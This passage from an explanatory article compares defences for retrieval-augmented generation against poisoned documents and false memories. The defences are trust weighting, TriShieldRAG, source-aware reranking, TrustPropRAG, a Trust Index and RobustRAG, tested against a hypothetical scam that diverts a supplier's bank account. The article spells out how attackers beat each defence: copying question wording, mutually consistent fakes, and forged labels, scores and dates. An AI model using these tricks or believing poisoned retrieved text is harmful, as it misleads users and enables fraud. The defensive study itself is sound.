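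All 360 false statements, about 1.2% of the memory, passed the system's screening. In an earlier run without an attack, the same screening had rejected 109 of 124,462 genuine exchanges because they contained text that looked like passwords.

Claude Sonnet 5 answered each question from the 15 exchanges that the search returned. As a defence, the system ranked trusted material higher. Every false statement was labelled "untrusted", and every genuine exchange was labelled "internal".

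| Set-up | Accuracy | Share of retrieved text that was false | Questions with a false statement ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 0.850 | 0% | 0% |
| Attack, trust ignored | 0.300 | 20.0% | 100% |
| Attack, trust weight 0.15 | 0.317 | 20.0% | 87% |
| Attack, trust weight 0.35 | 0.475 | 8.8% | 2% |

With the system's default weight of 0.15, accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.317. That is two more correct answers out of 120 questions, which could easily be chance. Karunanidhi, who developed the system, reports this as a failure of the default setting.

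### Why the default weight did nothing

The ranking score is a weighted sum:

score = similarity weight × similarity + trust weight × trust + smaller terms

Suppose a false statement and a true one are equal on the smaller terms. The true one has a trust value of 0.7 and the false one has 0. The false statement ranks higher if its advantage in similarity is worth more than its disadvantage in trust:

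similarity weight × similarity advantage > trust weight × 0.7

Dividing both sides by the similarity weight gives the margin that the attacker has to beat. With the default weights of 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust:

margin = 0.15 × 0.7 ÷ 0.60 = 0.175

The false statements reused the wording of the questions, which gave them a similarity advantage of 0.32 over the genuine evidence, nearly twice the margin. Anyone could have done this calculation before choosing the weight, but only with an estimate of the attacker's advantage.

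Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 for similarity and 0.35 for trust:

margin = 0.35 × 0.7 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 0.544

The margin now exceeded 0.32, and false statements almost never ranked first. But accuracy recovered only to 0.475, because false statements can do harm at lower ranks too, and on average more than one of the 15 retrieved exchanges was still false.

### When the truth comes from an untrusted source

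In that experiment, everything labelled untrusted was false, which is unrealistic. Karunanidhi therefore ran two more tests with the same questions.

In one, about 19% of the memory was harmless material labelled untrusted, alongside the same false statements. Ranking by trust with the higher weight raised accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700, so the defence can work when most untrusted material is honest. But none of the harmless untrusted material answered any of the questions, so hiding it also removed distractions. Karunanidhi calls 0.700 an upper bound for this reason.

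The other test, described earlier, contained no false statements, and the true answers were labelled "untrusted". With the higher weight, accuracy fell from 0.858 to 0.0417 because the search found the evidence for none of the questions, down from 99%.

In the earlier test, the same weight had let some of the attacker's statements through, and false statements still made up 8.8% of the retrieved text. Here, the true evidence from an untrusted channel never appeared, probably because honest speakers had not copied the wording of the questions as the attacker had. A heavy penalty on untrusted material can therefore fall hardest on people who aren't trying to get around it.

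Karunanidhi concludes that no setting of this formula is usable, because any weight high enough to stop an attacker would also exclude all untrusted material. The tests covered only two weights, so a setting with a margin just above 0.32 might do somewhat better. That setting would still hide a true untrusted statement whenever 15 trusted statements came within that margin, which is likely in a long history about related subjects.

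Nearly all the important information the company has about a supplier comes from outside. If it labelled external email untrusted and used the higher weight, a search might return staff messages about Norvane but none of Norvane's invoices. The company could check this cheaply on its own files, since the runs for both mixed tests cost $11.22 in model fees.

### Adding consistency to the score

TriShieldRAG, the system that Mohanty and colleagues built, combines three defences. The first is the screen for copied questions described earlier. Next, the system scores each retrieved document:

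trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

Provenance is 1 for an approved source, 0.5 for an unknown one and 0.1 for a known bad one. Consistency is the share of a document's words that also appear in the other retrieved documents, and relevance is the search software's own score. The system drops documents that score below 0.35. Three models from different companies then read the remaining documents and vote. If fewer than two agree, the system removes the least trusted third of the documents, searches again and holds another vote.

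TriShieldRAG reduced the success rate of the original *PoisonedRAG* attack on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the screen, which gave every poisoned document a suspicion score of exactly 0.5, the lowest score it blocks. When the attackers stopped copying the question into their documents, they got past the screen, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time with TriShieldRAG and 56% without it. On HotpotQA, it succeeded 85% of the time with the defence and 86% without it. TriShieldRAG therefore gave no useful protection against the modified attack on either collection, and only the Natural Questions results suggest that it does harm.

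The trust score failed because its consistency term measures shared wording. An attacker's documents all support the same claim and tend to use similar words, so each makes the others look more consistent. The researchers had expected this to become a problem once poisoned documents were a majority. In their measurements, poisoned documents began to look more consistent than clean ones when their share reached 0.214 on Natural Questions, 0.251 on HotpotQA and 0.558 on MS MARCO. The researchers reported that their formula for predicting this share in a new collection didn't work.

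The figure for MS MARCO is probably higher because its clean passages are short web texts that share a lot of standard wording. A company's invoices may share standard wording too, but a thief can copy it along with the template.

When one of the five documents was poisoned, a share of 0.2 and just below the lowest threshold, attacks still succeeded on 13% of questions. With two, they succeeded on 42%. The final vote didn't help, because all three models read the same documents. The 0.96 agreement on wrong answers mentioned earlier came when all five documents were poisoned. A second search after a split vote could make things worse, because by then the least trusted document was often the true one. Even with no attack, the system discarded a clean document on 11 of 100 questions, because the models had worded the same answer differently.

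### Labels that contained the answer

TriShieldRAG's provenance labels used knowledge that a real company wouldn't have. In the tests, the planted documents carried the source label "POISONED", which gave them a provenance value of 0.1. Ordinary documents matched no entry on the approved list and got 0.5. The clean documents therefore started with an advantage of:

0.45 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.18

Mohanty and colleagues disclose this and call the assumption unrealistic, because it means the system can already identify the attacker's documents. They also correct an earlier version of their paper, which said the labels weren't helping. The defence had this advantage in every condition they report, including against the adapted attack that beat it. Without the advantage, the results would probably have been worse.

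The paper also proves that the system can never drop a clean document from an approved source, because such a document scores at least 0.45. But the clean documents in the tests weren't from approved sources, so they were guaranteed a score of only 0.225, which is below the cut-off.

### How a false segment can outrank a true one

Suppose someone asks for Norvane's bank account. The search returns the supplier register's entry, which gives the account as 2291, and several false notices, which give it as 7730. The register entry is a short row, so it shares few words with the other results. The notices are written in full sentences that resemble the question and each other. The table shows the entry's trust score under TriShieldRAG's formula, and a notice's score under each of two labels.

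| Segment | Provenance | Consistency | Relevance | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True register entry | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.675 |
| False notice, source unknown | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.738 |
| False notice, known bad source | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.558 |

The software ranks the notices above the company's best record if it has no information about their source. If it has information that the source is bad, it ranks the register entry first, but the notices still score well above the 0.35 cut-off, so the models read them too.

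Changing the weights would change this example, but any weighted sum lets a high score on one term make up for a low score on another. Here the attacker can influence consistency and relevance, whose combined weight of 0.55 is greater than that of provenance. For bank account numbers, the company needs a rule that no score can override, such as accepting them only from the register.

### Multiplying instead of adding

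Some systems multiply a document's similarity to the query by a source score, so a low source score lowers the document's rank even when it closely matches the query. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, did this with 120 health documents. They chose the scores by hand, including 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government sources, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text.

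Among the top five results, the share on the right topic rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The share that was deliberately misleading fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, and it rose for two of the ten questions. This is a weak result, because all the misleading documents had low-scoring labels by design. The researchers note that an attacker could avoid the penalty entirely by giving false content a better label.

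Multiplication can also exclude sources. A peer-reviewed document with a similarity of 0.32 scores 0.304, while AI-generated text can't score more than 0.30 even if it matches the question perfectly. A true document with a low-scoring label could therefore be displaced by trusted documents that are barely relevant, much as in Karunanidhi's second mixed test.

### Spreading trust through a graph

Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, start with user feedback on some documents and use it to score the rest. Their system, TrustPropRAG, connects documents that come from the same source, support each other or contradict each other. It then looks for trust scores, τ, that keep the total of these penalties small:

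- **Same source or mutual support:** (τ₁ − τ₂)², which is smallest when the two scores are equal.
- **Contradiction:** (τ₁ + τ₂ − 1)², which is smallest when one score is high and the other correspondingly low.
- **Feedback:** the squared difference between a document's score and its feedback value, which is near 1 for reliable documents and near 0 for unreliable ones.

A contradiction alone doesn't show which document is wrong, so the system has to use the feedback to decide. It ranks documents by a mixture of trust and similarity.

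In the tests, simulated users had given feedback on 30% of the documents. The share of factual documents in the top five rose from 38–57% to 77–96%. The share of correct answers was 3 to 11 percentage points higher than with the best rival method. The system still improved answers when 40% of the feedback was wrong.

Part of this gain came from an unrealistic set-up. Two of the three question sets had no information about sources, so the researchers invented source groups and never put true and false documents in the same group. Any source link therefore connected true documents to true ones or false to false. When they removed these links, the share of factual documents fell from 92% to 79%. That was still well above the 51% for ordinary RAG, so links based on the documents' content also helped.

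A false notice sent from Norvane's own email account would be in the same group as its genuine letters. Suppose the notice has same-source links to ten letters with trust scores of 0.9, and contradicts one register entry that also has 0.9. If all the links have equal weight and the other scores stay fixed, the contradiction favours a score of 0.1 for the notice and each letter favours 0.9:

(10 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) ÷ 11 ≈ 0.83

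The thief's notice would get a high trust score because Norvane's letters had been honest.

### Showing the scores to the model

TrustPropRAG also puts each document's score in the prompt and tells the model to rely more on documents with higher scores. Li and Chen measured the effect of each step with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Set-up | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary RAG | 28% |
| Scores shown, but not yet adjusted using feedback and links | 27% |
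| Adjusted scores shown, ranking unchanged | 35% |
| Adjusted scores used for ranking only | 41% |
| Adjusted scores used for ranking and shown | 46% |

The model used the scores when they were informative, but ranking helped more. A score in a prompt is also only text, so an attacker could write a high score into a document, and the model might mistake it for the real one.

### The Trust Index

A trust score need not depend on the source at all. Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, calculate one for each answer, using the retrieved documents:

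trust index = 0.40 × factuality + 0.35 × consistency + 0.25 × (1 − poison probability)

The factuality term measures whether the retrieved documents support the answer, not whether the answer is true, so an answer that repeats a false notice word for word scores high. Consistency measures whether the documents agree, and the poison probability comes from signs such as suspicious phrases and contradictions.

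The poison term can lower the index by at most 0.25, so an answer could pass even when the software rates a document as almost certainly poisoned. The researchers therefore reduce the index further when the poison probability is above 0.70. In their example, an answer with an index of 0.59 and a poison probability of 0.9 would otherwise pass the 0.5 threshold. The adjustment multiplies its index by 0.733, giving 0.43, so the system flags it.

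On one set of questions with a mixture of attacks, the system classified 91% of cases correctly. Trusting everything would have scored 85%, because only about 15 of the 100 cases were poisoned. The system raised no false alarms but caught only 40% of the poisoned cases. It caught every injected instruction but none of the edits that swapped one name or number for another. In a smaller test on rules for writing secure software, it caught 58% of such swaps, but more than two-thirds of its alarms were false.

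The index also doesn't transfer well. On FEVER, another set of questions, it was right 73% of the time, which is worse than trusting everything. The best threshold ranged from 0.43 to 0.71 across three models, because cautious phrasing in an answer lowers the factuality score. A company that changed its model would have to set the threshold again.

### Capping untrusted material

Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the retrieved text can come from untrusted sources, instead of lowering the scores of those sources. For example, untrusted material might fill at most three of the 15 places. An attacker couldn't get past the limit by matching the question more closely, and true material from an untrusted channel would keep some places. Mohanty and colleagues also list a per-source limit as future work. Neither study tested the idea.

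The false-memory experiment shows how hard it would be to choose the limit. With no defence, the attacker's statements filled exactly three of the 15 places and reduced accuracy to 0.300, so a cap of three would have changed nothing. A cap of one would admit only the best-matching untrusted statement, which would usually be the attacker's. An attack like CorruptRAG can succeed with a single document, so only a cap of zero would reliably stop such attacks, and that would again exclude honest untrusted sources.

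### Answering from each segment separately

RobustRAG, presented by Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, does without source scores. It limits how much influence any one passage can have:

1. Give the model each retrieved passage separately, or in small groups, and ask the question each time.
2. Discard the "I don't know" answers.
3. Count the keywords in the remaining answers, with each answer adding at most one to a keyword's count.
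4. Have the model write a final answer from the most common keywords, without seeing the passages.

If the model reads each passage separately, a false passage can affect only one answer, however persuasive it is. This gives the votes some of the independence that TriShieldRAG's votes lacked.

The method also allows a kind of proof that an attacker can't change the result of a simple vote if the leading answer from the genuine passages is ahead by more than the number of malicious passages. Suppose a search about Norvane returns nine genuine passages and one false notice. If seven of the genuine passages lead to 2291 and two to "I don't know", the false notice's single vote for 7730 doesn't change the result.

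With no attack, RobustRAG answered 71% of one set of questions correctly, and ordinary RAG answered 69%. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove the answer would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote. Their tests mostly assumed one malicious passage among ten. In practice, the method reduced attack success rates from over 90% to about 10%. The tests used old models, such as GPT-3.5, but the argument about votes doesn't depend on the model.

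The guarantee requires useful genuine passages to outnumber malicious ones. Otherwise, the researchers say, even a person couldn't answer correctly from the passages alone. The standard test in *PRA-RAG* (2026), a later method with similar aims, also poisons only a minority of the retrieved texts, one of eight. Genuine passages may not be the majority in a company's files, and if only the register and one false notice mention the account, the vote is tied. Patil's own version of RobustRAG also stopped few of the attacks with altered tax figures described earlier.

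A vote can also reject correct information. If Norvane really changed banks, its old invoices would outvote the first correct notice, as they would in a claim registry. Giving more weight to recent documents would fix this case, but Xiang and colleagues don't rely on dates because attackers can fake them.
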